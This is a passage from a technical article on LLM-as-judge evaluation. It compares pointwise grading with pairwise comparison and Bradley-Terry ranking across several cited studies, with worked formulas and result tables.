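$$\bar{g} = \sum_s s\,p(s)$$

Here $p(s)$ is the probability of grade $s$, rescaled so that the probabilities of the valid grades add up to 1. Suppose the judge has a 60% chance of giving the first database diagnosis a 7 and a 40% chance of giving it an 8. For the second diagnosis, the chances are 80% for a 7 and 20% for a 6. The most likely grade is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.4 and 6.8. The social-science study in which grading tended to beat comparison used averages like these.

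Many commercial models don't reveal these probabilities, but the operator can instead ask for the same grade several times, with some randomness in the model's output, and average the results. On 500 prompts with four responses each, GPT-5's highest grade was tied 99% of the time. Averaging five grades per response reduced this to 29%. Accuracy rose much less, from 48.4% to 51.4%, so averaging evidently often broke ties in favor of the wrong response. Grading every response once, and regrading only the top two when they were close, raised accuracy almost as much, to 51.0%, with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

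Comparison was better at separating responses that tied when graded. In a test on 7,000 pairs, GPT-5 gave both responses the same grade in 3,662 pairs where the reference labels favoured one. When it compared the responses in these pairs, it named a winner 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases.

Comparison was more accurate than grading over all 7,000 pairs, however ties are counted. With ties counted as half correct, effective pairwise accuracy was 60.5% for grading and 80.6% for comparison. With ties left out, the figures were 75.2% and 81.1%, and with ties counted as errors, they were roughly 30% and 78%. Comparison's lead therefore ranges from 6 points to nearly 50, whereas in Liu and colleagues' data the treatment of ties changes which format is more accurate. The set includes 500 pairs in which one response was deliberately unhelpful, and these raise the accuracy of both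 formats.

A fair test also has to give both formats the same resources. If the experimenter averages five grades for each answer, the judge should get a similar number of calls for comparing. If grades use token probabilities, comparisons can use the probability of "A" averaged over both orders of the answers. Otherwise the test measures the benefit of averaging along with the benefit of the format.

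### Why a judge that looks good overall can pick badly

Operators often check a judge by correlating its grades with reference labels over a whole dataset. In the main experiment of *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 graded four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its grades correlated with the labels at 0.47, which many teams would accept, but the response it graded highest was the best of the four only 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick.

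The study measures the benefit of using the judge by *recovery*, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieves:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of the judge's picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}{\text{quality of the best responses} - \text{quality of random picks}}$$

GPT-5's grades recovered 21.0%.

The high correlation came mainly from differences between prompts. Some prompts get good responses from every model and others get poor ones, and a judge can detect this without being able to rank the responses to a single prompt. If a judge gave 9 to every answer to an easy question and 4 to every answer to a hard one, its scores could correlate well with true quality, but it would give the same score to both answers in every pair an operator has to choose between.

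A short calculation shows how little the correlation depended on choosing well. Of the variance in GPT-5's grades, 26% was within prompts, as was 19% of the variance in the labels. The overall correlation is a weighted sum of the correlation between prompt averages and the correlation within prompts:

$$r = r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{0.74 \times 0.81} + r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19}$$

The weights are 0.77 and 0.22. The study found $r_{\text{within}} = 0.27$, so the second term is $0.22 \times 0.27$, or about 0.06. Telling apart responses to the same prompt therefore accounted for only about 0.06 of the 0.47 correlation.

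A matched test that pooled pairs across questions would have the same defect, because it would credit the judge for preferring an answer to an easy question over an answer to a hard one. If the judge's standard shifts between questions, pooling can also understate the judge's skill, as it does in the signal-detection forecasts.

The choice of candidates can distort the result even when the experimenter evaluates the judge within each prompt. The study also included a deliberately bad response to each prompt. Adding these responses to the analysis raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at choosing among the ordinary responses.

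Comparison greatly improved the choice between two responses. On the 7,000 pairs, recovery was 21.1% when GPT-5 graded them and 61.2% when it compared them. The evidence for choosing among four responses is contradictory. On 3,741 prompts, counting up the available comparisons gave 51.3% recovery, while grades gave 20.7%. But only 0.02% of prompts had comparisons for all six pairs, so many of the winning responses had not been compared with all three others.

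A smaller experiment did collect all six, and grading won.

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery by grading | Recovery by comparing all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

Comparing also used more than twice as many tokens. These samples are small, and GPT-5's grades recovered 79.8% on the 40 prompts but only 21.0% on the full 5,000, so generalising from them would be unwise. They still show that an operator who plans to choose among four answers should test that choice directly instead of relying on results from pairs. For ranking whole systems across many prompts, the overall correlation can still be a suitable check.

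### A test in which neither format won

Alali and colleagues compared the formats across 144 combinations of 12 judge models, four qualities of a reply (relevance, coherence, aggressiveness and suitability for use) and three styles of prompt. The models graded each reply and also compared pairs of replies, choosing A, B or tie. The researchers converted the grades into A, B or tie for the same pairs, and converted experts' grades in the same way to produce the reference labels. The judge, pairs, reference labels and measure were therefore the same for both formats.

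For replies to the same post, comparison agreed better with the experts in 79 combinations and grading in 65 (p = 0.073). For replies to different posts, comparison agreed better in 84 and grading in 59, with one tied (p = 0.188). Neither difference was statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that the formats are equally good. The average also hides large differences between judges, which are visible in some of the kappas for coherence.

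| Judge and prompt | Comparison | Grading |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B, definition only | 0.245 | 0.353 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, criteria split into questions | 0.232 | 0 |
| Mixtral 8×7B, with examples | 0.074 | 0.343 |
| Command R 7B, definition only | 0.185 | 0 |

The zeros come from judges that gave every reply the same grade, which makes every pair a tie. Four of the 12 models did this in 47 of their 48 combinations. Qwen 2.5 72B did it with one style of prompt, but with another its grades were clearly better than its comparisons. That lead was 0.107, with a cluster bootstrap interval of 0.053 to 0.163, which doesn't account for this being one case out of 144. When a judge's grades are useless, either switching to comparisons or changing the prompt can produce useful judgments.

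Two features of the design probably put comparison at a disadvantage. The researchers don't mention swapping the order of the replies, so a preference for the first or second reply could have lowered the comparison scores without affecting the grades. The reference labels were also coarse. The experts gave 95% of the replies a 1 or a 2 for coherence, so about half of the pairs had "tie" as the correct verdict. A judge that correctly picked the better of two replies with the same expert grade would have been marked wrong. Using only pairs with a known winner avoids this problem.

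### When comparison only moves the scores

Comparison can also do better than grading because of where its scores fall relative to a pass mark. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o-mini judge 232 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, from their titles and abstracts. In one condition it graded each paper from 1 to 10. In another it compared random pairs, about ten per paper, and the researchers turned the results into Elo ratings. These ratings, also used in chess, rise after a win, and rise more if the opponent was highly rated.

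The two formats ordered the papers about equally well. The rank correlation with the human reviewers' scores was 0.422 for grades and 0.410 for Elo ratings. But when the researchers rejected every paper that scored below 6, they rejected 66.4% of the papers that the reviewers had scored below 6 if they used Elo ratings, and 4.3% if they used grades. Kappa for the accept/reject decisions was 0.267 for Elo and 0.034 for grading. These decisions alone would make GPT-4o-mini look like a much better reviewer when comparing, even though its rankings were about equally accurate in both formats.

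The cause was leniency. GPT-4o-mini gave 97% of the papers between 6 and 8, so hardly any fell below the pass mark. Elo ratings have no natural scale, and the researchers stretched them to run from 1 for the lowest paper to 10 for the highest:

$$\text{score} = 1 + 9\,\frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

This formula forces the scores to spread out whether or not the judge has any skill, and part of Elo's success at rejecting papers came from it.

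The researchers moved each format's pass mark until the format rejected the same share of papers as the human reviewers did, so that the comparison would depend on how each format ordered the papers and not on where its scores fell. They ran this control on a much larger set of submissions to the same conference. With the pass mark at 6, kappa was 0.004 for grading and 0.076 for Elo. With the adjusted pass marks, grading rose to 0.112 and Elo barely moved, to 0.079. Grading was now ahead by 0.032, with an interval from 0.006 to 0.058. Neither format was good enough to use. By the reviewers' scores, about 59.5% of the papers deserved rejection, and rejecting every paper would have been right more often than either format.

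The adjustment requires the true rejection rate, which an operator would have to estimate. The same correction helped the lenient tumour detector.

The number of calls doesn't explain the result. On the larger set, grading used 3 calls per paper and Elo used 12.5. On the smaller set, the researchers gave both formats 5 calls per paper. The average of five grades had a rank correlation of 0.482 with the reviewers' scores, compared with 0.410 for Elo. Its kappa was also higher with adjusted pass marks (0.296 against 0.225). With the pass mark left at 6, averaging didn't help, because the judge's grades were consistently generous and averaging them didn't correct that.

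The comparisons might have done better if they had been combined differently. Elo ratings depend on the order of the results, and Huang and Zhou acknowledge that fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the results at once would have been stronger. The test also doesn't settle how the two formats perform when both answers are to the same question. In the error model, every paper is its own question, so comparing two papers can't cancel an error that the judge makes about one paper's topic. It can cancel only the judge's general leniency, which moving the pass mark also removes.

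## How the advantage changes with the strength of the judge

The idea that weaker judges should compare draws heavily on research on search engines. In *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (2023), Qin, Jagerman and colleagues tested whether open models of moderate size could rank passages by how well they answer a query. They argued that grading is too hard for such models because ranking by grade works only if a grade means the same thing from one passage to the next, while a comparison only requires the model to decide which of two passages answers the query better. Liusie, Manakul and Gales made a similar argument for judging generated text, such as summaries, in *LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024).

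In Qin and colleagues' experiments, a keyword search supplied 100 passages for each query. In the grading version, the model said yes or no to each passage, and the probability of its answer supplied the score:

$$s = \begin{cases} 1 + p(\text{Yes}) & \text{if the model says yes} \\ 1 - p(\text{No}) & \text{if it says no} \end{cases}$$

Scores like these should rarely tie, so coarse grades are unlikely to explain a poor result. In the comparison version, the model saw every pair of passages in both orders. A passage earned one point for each passage it beat in both orders, and half a point for each one where the two verdicts conflicted. The table shows NDCG@10, a measure out of 100 that rises when the most relevant passages are near the top of the first ten.

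| Test set | Model | Yes/no grading | Comparing all pairs | Comparison's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2019, 43 queries | Flan-T5-XXL, 11B | 64.5 | 69.9 | 5.4 |
| TREC 2019, 43 queries | Flan-UL2, 20B | 64.6 | 72.4 | 7.8 |
| TREC 2020, 54 queries | Flan-T5-XXL, 11B | 62.6 | 69.9 | 7.3 |
| TREC 2020, 54 queries | Flan-UL2, 20B | 65.4 | 70.7 | 5.3 |
| Average of seven BEIR sets | Flan-T5-XXL, 11B | 43.3 | 51.7 | 8.4 |
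| Average of seven BEIR sets | Flan-UL2, 20B | 45.2 | 52.8 | 7.5 |

Comparison beat yes/no grading every time, but its average lead over the three rows for each model was about the same, at 7.0 points for the 11B model and 6.9 for the 20B model. A 3B model also compared well, scoring 69.8, 68.1 and 51.3 on the three tests. The researchers report no yes/no grades from it, so it is unclear whether comparing helped it more than it helped the larger models.

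The experiment doesn't show that one comparison is more accurate than one grade, because comparison also used far more computation. Grading took 100 calls per query, while comparing all pairs in both orders took 9,900. The researchers also had the 20B model work up the list once, comparing neighbouring passages and swapping them where necessary. This took about 198 calls, and on the 2019 queries it scored 57.6, well below the 64.6 for grading. One pass mostly just moves the best passage to the top, and it did beat grading when only the first place counted (78.3 against 70.9). Ten passes (roughly 2,000 calls) did as well as comparing all pairs.

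### Which of the judge's errors gets smaller

In the error model, a judge can become stronger by reading answers better, which reduces its answer-specific error, or by using a steadier standard, which reduces its shared error. The two improvements have opposite effects on comparison's advantage over pass/fail grading. The table uses invented numbers, with the quality gap and the margin to the standard both equal to 1.

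| Judge | $s_b$ | $s_e$ | Comparison right | Grade right | Comparison's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads badly, unreliable standard | 1 | 2 | 64% | 67% | −3 |
| Reads well, unreliable standard | 1 | 0.5 | 92% | 81% | +11 |
| Reads well, steady standard | 0.25 | 0.5 | 92% | 96% | −4 |

For the weakest judge in the table, comparing works slightly worse than grading, even though the judge's standard is poor, because it misreads both answers so often. When its reading improves, comparing works much better than grading. When its standard improves as well, grading works better again.

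In signal detection theory, the advantage of comparing outputs over giving an unbiased pass/fail verdict is also largest for a moderately sensitive judge, and close to zero for a judge that can barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Neither model supports a general rule that the weakest judges gain most from comparing, so answering the question requires experiments in which judges of different strengths both grade and compare the same outputs.

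### A test with a weaker and a stronger judge

Hao Yu ran such an experiment in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as the weaker judge and Gemini 3.5 Flash as the stronger one. Yu registered the tests and some predictions in advance. One was that the gap between the formats would be narrower for the stronger judge, as the popular claim implies, but the gap was wider.

The judges evaluated landings in LunarLander, a simple simulator in which a program fires a spacecraft's engines to bring it down on a pad. Yu took 279 moments from five stages of a program's training. At each moment several landings were in progress, and a text described the rest of each landing, including the spacecraft's positions, its engine use and whether it crashed. This gave 2,046 descriptions and 6,792 pairs of descriptions from the same moment.

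Each judge did three tasks. It scored every description from 0 to 10. It ranked all the descriptions from the same moment twice, with the descriptions in a different order each time and ties allowed. It also compared descriptions two at a time, in both orders, and could call them the same. To save money, Yu asked for only about three direct comparisons per moment, 823 in all. The true order came from the simulator's reward for the rest of the flight. Accuracy in the table is effective pairwise accuracy, and the brackets show 95% intervals from a cluster bootstrap over the moments.

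| | Flash-Lite (weaker) | Flash (stronger) |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring each description | 57.1% | 55.3% |
| Ranking the group | 64.3% | 65.7% |
| Comparing two directly | 65.2% | 66.0% |
| Pairs with tied scores | 47% | 50% |
| Lead of ranking over scoring, points | 7.2 [5.5, 9.0] | 10.5 [8.5, 12.5] |
| Lead of direct comparison over scoring, points | 8.2 [5.3, 11.2] | 9.9 [6.2, 13.6] |

The leads Yu reports for direct comparison differ slightly from those calculated from the first and third rows, presumably because Yu used only the 823 pairs.

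Both judges were clearly better at ranking and comparing than at scoring. Whether this lead grows with the judge's strength depends on the format, though the growth is fairly clear for group ranking. Flash, the stronger judge, ranked 1.4 points more accurately than Flash-Lite (interval 0.3 to 2.5) but scored 1.8 points less accurately (interval 0.2 to 3.3).

Direct comparison's lead grows by only 1.7 points, and the intervals for the two judges overlap almost entirely. Yu reports no test of this difference. Treating the two leads as independent gives an interval for the difference of about −3 to +6. Both judges saw the same pairs, so the leads are not independent, but their errors would have to correlate at about 0.9 for the growth to be statistically significant. The data are consistent with direct comparison helping both judges equally.

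Yu attributes the stronger judge's poor scoring to its use of the scale. Flash gave 274 descriptions a 0 and 731 a 9, so these two scores cover almost half of the descriptions and leave half of the pairs tied. Its rankings tied only 2.7% of the time. This accounts for much of comparison's lead, but not for much of its growth, because the weaker judge's scores tied nearly as often. The table's figures allow a rough check. If ties make up a share $T$ of the pairs and effective accuracy is $A$, the accuracy on pairs with different scores is

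$$\frac{A - T/2}{1 - T}$$

which is about 63% for Flash-Lite and 61% for Flash. Had Flash kept the weaker judge's 63%, the extra ties would have lowered its effective accuracy by only about 0.4 points. Most of its 1.8-point deficit therefore came from pairs to which it gave different scores in the wrong order.

Part of the deficit could also come from using the simulator's reward as the standard of truth. The judges' instructions described coming to rest on the pad as the ideal outcome. They didn't mention that the simulator gives no landing bonus if the engines are still firing slightly when time runs out. In 76% of the flights that ran out of time, the lander was already standing motionless on both legs. When one flight had come to rest and the other had run out of time, the judges agreed with the reward in only 62–66% of pairs. When one flight had crashed and the other hadn't, they agreed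 with it in essentially every pair. A judge that gave a 9 to every lander standing safely on the pad would be following its instructions, but Yu's measure would penalise it.

The formats also had unequal resources. Each direct comparison combined two calls, one for each order of the descriptions, while the main analysis used one score per description. Averaging several scores might have reduced direct comparison's lead for both judges.

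Neither judge was weak in the sense used here. The landings came from a small neural network trained in the simulator, and the judges only had to read a short list of physical facts about each one. The result is evidence against the idea that comparison's advantage always fades as judges improve, but it is much weaker evidence about judges that have to follow arguments they couldn't have produced.

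The small experiment on choosing the best of four responses doesn't support the popular claim either, because switching from grading to comparing hurt GPT-4.1-mini at least as much as it hurt GPT-5.

### More judges, but only comparisons

*REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is much larger than Yu's study and covers a wider range of judges, but it doesn't test grading. It combined 25 open models with 15 ways of prompting a judge, and checked the verdicts against human choices on four datasets. All 15 methods end with the judge choosing between two outputs. They differ in what the judge does first, such as listing criteria, writing its own answer to the instruction or debating the choice in several roles.

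The table shows seven of the judges. The last column gives the improvement over just asking which output is better, when the researchers chose the most helpful other method for each dataset.

| Judge | Average accuracy over the 15 methods | Gain from the best method, points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 84.2% | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.1% | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.7% | 6.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 60.7% | 4.5 |
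| Llama 2 13B | 54.9% | 3.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8% | 9.2 |
| Gemma 2B | 50.3% | 3.6 |

Within a model family, larger models were better at comparing outputs, but size is a poor guide to this ability across generations. Llama 3.1 8B was more accurate than Llama 2 70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters. An operator should therefore measure a judge's strength on the task instead of inferring it from the parameter count.

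Weaker models tended to gain more from a better method. The rank correlation between a model's accuracy with the simple question and its best gain was −0.455. These gains come from different ways of comparing, so they don't show that weaker judges find comparing easier than grading. They are also exaggerated, because the best of 14 alternatives was picked on the same data used to measure the gain. This matters most for a judge whose results are mostly noise. Llama 2 7B's largest gain, 23.5 points, was on a dataset with only 100 pairs.

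For the ten weakest models, the most effective method was to write notes on each output separately and then compare the two using those notes. Over all 25 models, this raised average accuracy from 66.2% to 67.9%. Most of the improvement came from a dataset built to mislead judges, where accuracy rose from 53.5% to 61.8%. On summaries written to detailed instructions, accuracy fell from 66.0% to 63.8%. A weak judge may need to read each answer separately to assess it properly, even if it compares the answers afterwards. Someone choosing a format for such a judge could test this mixed method alongside plain grading and comparison.

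### The floor

Some judges are too weak to compare outputs reliably. The two weakest in the last table were right about half the time on average, which is what guessing would achieve. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen 3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The models chose between two responses from RewardBench, a collection of pairs in which one response is known to be better, and saw each pair in both orders.

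The table gives accuracy on the categories "Chat Hard", where the differences are often subtle, and "Safety", which includes deciding when to refuse a request.

| What the judge received | 0.6B, Chat Hard | 0.6B, Safety | 1.7B, Chat Hard | 1.7B, Safety | 4B, Chat Hard | 4B, Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question and two responses | 44.5% | 47.8% | 46.6% | 71.6% | 60.1% | 84.2% |
| Seven worked examples as well | 48.4% | 58.0% | 52.1% | 79.8% | 69.4% | 91.7% |
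| A written rubric as well | 44.7% | 44.0% | 49.7% | 84.5% | 68.9% | 95.3% |
| Room to reason before answering | 46.6% | 48.1% | 60.1% | 71.7% | 78.8% | 87.7% |

The smallest model scored below 50% on Chat Hard in every setting tested, choosing the worse response slightly more often than the better one. Choosing based only on the order of the responses would give exactly 50%, so an order preference alone can't explain these results.

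Jayarao and colleagues conclude that the 0.6B model also fails to exceed 50% on Safety, but their figures show it scoring 56–58% when given worked examples. Letting the model reason raised its score from 64.0% to 83.0% on ordinary chat and from 51.5% to 70.3% on reasoning problems. How weak a judge can be and still be useful therefore depends on the task and on the help it gets.

A rubric is of little use to a judge that can't tell whether a response meets it. Adding one raised Safety accuracy by 13 points for the 1.7B model and 11 for the 4B model, but lowered it by 4 for the 0.6B model.

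The study didn't test the smallest model's grading, so another format might still help it. If its comparisons fail because it can't detect which response is better, the signal-detection model predicts that its grades will fail too. But a judge can also be right only about 50% of the time because it chooses by the order of the responses, and in that case its grades could still contain useful information. When a judge's comparisons are at chance, an operator should check its grades on a few known answers before ruling it out, but changing the format won't help if the grades are at chance too.

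### When a small judge has to grade

Sometimes a judge has only one output to assess. Suppose an AI agent repairing the database from the earlier example proposes a command that deletes a damaged index. A judge has to approve or block the command before the agent continues. The operator could have the agent propose a second command for comparison, but this would delay every step, and the better of the two could still destroy data.

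Operators often want a small model for this job because it is cheap to run and fast on their own machines. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) tried to make such a model grade better. They argue that ordinary training examples are an inefficient way to teach a standard. A command that passes and one that fails usually come from different situations and also differ in length, style and subject, so training on them doesn't isolate the difference that decided the label.

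Their method adds comparisons to the training but not to the judge's eventual job:

1. Take a response that already has a correct pass or fail label.
2. Have a second model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write another response to the same request that deserves the opposite label and otherwise changes as little as possible.
3. Have a third model, DeepSeek-R1, compare the two in both orders, and keep the pair only if it picks the intended one both times.
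4. Train the small judge on the original grading examples and the new pairs together.
5. Use the trained judge only for grading.

The researchers trained separate versions of Qwen3-8B to apply six pass/fail criteria, including whether a response contained hallucinations, encouraged crime or gave a software tool the right parameters. The table shows the average macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to passes and fails.

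| Training | Macro-F1 when grading |
|---|---|
| None | 74.5 |
| Grading examples only | 87.9 |
| Comparison pairs only | 75.9 |
| Weighted average of the two trained models | 86.6 |
| Grading examples and pairs together | 90.4 |

Training on comparison pairs alone improved the model's grading by only 1.4 points, which is consistent with the earlier point that comparisons don't establish where "acceptable" begins. Training on ordinary grading examples added 13.4 points, and the pairs added another 2.5 once the model had those examples. The gains from adding pairs ranged from 4.7 points for hallucination to 0.9 for harmful content, which is within the normal variation between runs.

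The researchers explain when pairs should help with an approximation to the training process. Let $w$ be the share of grading examples in the combined training, $\theta_g$ the value of one of the model's parameters that is best for grading, and $\theta_c$ the value that is best for comparing. Let $h_g$ and $h_c$ be the curvatures of the two losses, meaning how sharply each kind of error rises as the parameter moves away from its best value. For a single parameter, combined training settles at

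$$\theta = \frac{w\,h_g\,\theta_g + (1 - w)\,h_c\,\theta_c}{w\,h_g + (1 - w)\,h_c}$$

In an invented example, $w$ is 0.5 and $h_g$ is 1 for two of the judge's parameters. One parameter affects how the judge reacts to an answer's length. The pairs hold length nearly constant, so they provide little information about this parameter, and its $h_c$ is only 0.1. Combined training moves it 9% of the way from $\theta_g$ to $\theta_c$. The other parameter affects whether the judge notices a wrong tool parameter, which is the one thing that differs within a pair. Its $h_c$ is 4, so combined training moves it 80% of the way. An equal average of two separately trained models would move both parameters 50% of the way, regardless of how much information the pairs provide about each.

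This gives two conditions for a gain. First, a judge that already grades correctly should also get the pairs right, so that learning from them doesn't make its grading worse. Second, the responses in a pair should differ in the feature that decides the label and in little else. A separately collected set of comparisons may meet neither condition. It can bias the judge's grades, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind won't remove the bias.

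Averaging two models can still be better when their training data are unrelated, because their random errors then partly cancel. The earlier project Prometheus 2 used separate collections of grades and comparisons, and found that averaging beat combined training. With the counterfactual pairs, averaging did worse than training on grading examples alone on four of the six criteria, even with the best of the three weights tested for each. Zangooei and colleagues offer their conditions as a conjecture, which the results support only indirectly.

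The 2.5-point gain is somewhat uncertain. The researchers trained each version only once, so the reported variation comes from repeated grading by the same trained model and leaves out differences between training runs. They also didn't try adding the new responses as extra grading examples, so some of the gain may come from having more labelled responses rather than from seeing them in pairs.

For the correctness criterion, some test questions also appeared in training with a different answer. If the training answer was wrong, the method generated a correct one, which could closely resemble the test answer. This might have helped the combined method more than the others.

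With the combined training, the 8B judge averaged 11.8 points more than Gemini 3.6 Flash, the best of three much larger models that received only instructions. A small judge can evidently learn a narrow standard better than a large model can infer it from a prompt. But the training needs correctly labelled responses, about 400 to 700 for each criterion here. Those labels may be the hardest part to obtain for a judge meant to check work that its operators can't evaluate themselves.

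## Ranking whole systems with a weak judge's comparisons

An operator who can't label answers may only need to know which of three systems to trust with database repairs. The operator can give all three the same few hundred questions, have a weak judge compare their answers, and rank the systems by how often they win. No single verdict has to be right, because many of the judge's mistakes will cancel out in the totals. Mistakes that depend on which system wrote the answer won't cancel out.

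### Which mistakes cancel out

Suppose two systems answer the same questions and are right with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$. When exactly one of the two answers is right, the judge picks it with probability $a$. In a share $u$ of the pairs, both answers are right or both are wrong, and there the judge picks the first system's answer with probability $h$. The first system's win rate is then

$$\text{win rate} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)(p_1 - p_2) + u\left(h - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

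If the judge picks each system equally often when neither answer is better, $h$ is 1/2 and the last term vanishes. The more accurate system then wins more than half the time, as long as $a$ is above 1/2. For example, if $a = 0.7$ and the two systems are right on 60% and 50% of the questions, the better system wins 52% of the comparisons. That margin is small, but over 2,500 questions it is two standard errors above half.

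The last term doesn't shrink as the operator adds questions. If $u$ is 0.58 and the judge picks the weaker system's answer in 54% of those pairs because of its formatting, the weaker system gains 2.3 points and comes out ahead. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) argues that tests on individual responses overlook this kind of bias because they ignore which system wrote each response.

Errors in grades cancel in the same way. If a judge passes a share $H$ of right answers and a share $F$ of wrong ones, a system that is right with probability $p$ has a pass rate of

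$$F + (H - F)\,p$$

This rises with $p$ whenever $H$ exceeds $F$. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that pass/fail grades from such a judge recover the true ranking, given enough questions, if $H$ and $F$ are the same for every system. This is not guaranteed with three or more grades. For example, suppose a judge gives a 3 to 90% of the answers that deserve a 2, and makes no other mistakes. A system whose answers all deserve a 2 then averages 2.9 instead of 2, and ranks above a system with 60% 3s and 40% 1s, which correctly averages 2.2.

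Averaging over many questions doesn't by itself favour comparison. Coarse grades often leave two individual answers tied, but these ties matter much less when an operator adds up hundreds of grades.

### The Bradley-Terry model

With two systems, the win rate is enough to rank them. With more, some systems may face harder opponents than others, and the Bradley-Terry model corrects for this. It gives each system a positive strength $\pi$ and sets

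$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

This is the earlier formula with $s = \ln \pi$. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, traces it to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and notes that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Zermelo's method starts with any positive strengths and repeatedly updates them:

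$$\pi_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i}{\sum_j n_{ij}/(\pi_i + \pi_j)}$$

Here $w_i$ is the number of comparisons system $i$ won, and $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between $i$ and $j$. A weak opponent makes the denominator larger, so a win over it adds less.

In an invented example, the judge compares systems A and B on 20 questions, and A wins 14. It compares B and C on 10 questions, and B wins 6. It never compares A with C. B has won 12 of its 30 comparisons and C has won 4 of its 10, so both have a win rate of 40%.

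| Update | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After one | 1.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| After two | 1.54 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Final, with C set to 1 | 3.50 | 1.50 | 1 |

The model ranks B above C because two-thirds of B's comparisons were against A. It also predicts that A would beat C in 78% (3.5/4.5) of comparisons.

Only the ratios between the strengths matter. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley--Terry model* (2026) states that a unique fit exists exactly when the results are strongly connected, meaning that however the systems are divided into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. If a system never loses, the condition fails and there is no best fit, because raising that system's strength always improves the fit. Zermelo's updates always reach the solution when there is one, but they do so slowly, and Newman's variant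 is faster.

If every pair of systems has been compared equally often, the fitted model ranks them by total wins. The model also describes each system with a single number, its strength, so it can't fit results in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

### A test against known answers

In *Correct Looks Better* (ICML 2026), Remeli and Hardt tested whether such rankings match the systems' true accuracy. They used five benchmarks with known answers and withheld those answers from the judges. For multiple-choice benchmarks, they removed the options so that the systems had to write out their answers.

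| Benchmark | Content | Systems | Questions | Comparisons | Comparisons ÷ answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Many academic subjects | 12 | 492 | 30,000 | 5.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level problems | 10 | 126 | 5,000 | 4.0 |
| SimpleQA | Factual questions | 11 | 500 | 10,000 | 1.8 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 27 | 1,318 | 100,000 | 2.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17 reasoning tasks | 13 | 4,583 | 115,000 | 1.9 |

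Five models served as judges. In the comparison arm, the judge saw a question and two answers and chose the answer it was more confident was correct, and the researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results. In the grading arm, the judge saw one answer and marked it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The researchers prompted it to guess if it didn't know.

The next table gives Kendall's tau between each ranking and the accuracy ranking, with comparison first and grading second. A tau of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The share of system pairs in the wrong order is $(1 - \tau)/2$.

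| Judge | SimpleQA | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4 | 0.16 / −0.48 | 0.91 / −0.09 | 0.51 / 0.07 | 0.59 / 0.19 | 0.85 / 0.44 | 0.60 / 0.03 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.56 / 0.24 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.82 / 0.87 | 0.85 / 0.91 | 0.85 / 0.90 | 0.79 / 0.76 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.71 / 0.66 | 0.88 / 0.85 | 0.78 / 0.91 | 0.87 / 0.86 | 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.83 / 0.83 |
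| gemma-3-27b-it | 0.24 / 0.67 | 0.88 / 0.67 | 0.69 / 0.38 | 0.70 / 0.71 | 0.74 / 0.62 | 0.65 / 0.61 |
| o3 | 0.82 / 0.96 | 0.73 / 0.88 | 0.82 / 0.69 | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.82 / 0.85 |

The best-known result is on SimpleQA, where gpt-oss-20b answers 4.9% of the questions correctly, the lowest score among the systems ranked. As a judge, it misordered 21 of the 55 system pairs (38.2%) when grading and 11 (20%) when comparing. (The tau of 0.56 would mean 12 misordered pairs when comparing, one more than this.) The strong judge o3, which answers 59.3% correctly, misordered only one pair when grading and five when comparing.

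Remeli and Hardt point out that at the frontier an operator can't easily tell whether the chosen judge is weak or strong. Comparison is then safer, because its worst tau in the table is 0.16, compared with −0.48 for grading.

The rest of the table is weaker evidence that weak judges should compare. On the other four benchmarks, gpt-oss-20b ranked the systems slightly better by grading, so its higher average for comparison comes entirely from SimpleQA. gpt-oss-20b was itself in the top half of the systems on those four, so it was a weak judge only on SimpleQA. Comparison ranked the systems better in 15 of the table's 25 cells, and phi-4 accounts for five of those.

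The method of combining comparisons also matters. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the average tau was 0.79 for Bradley-Terry, 0.77 for plain win rates and 0.72 for Elo ratings. Huang and Zhou used Elo in their test on conference papers, which may have made comparison perform somewhat worse.

### Was the test fair to grading?

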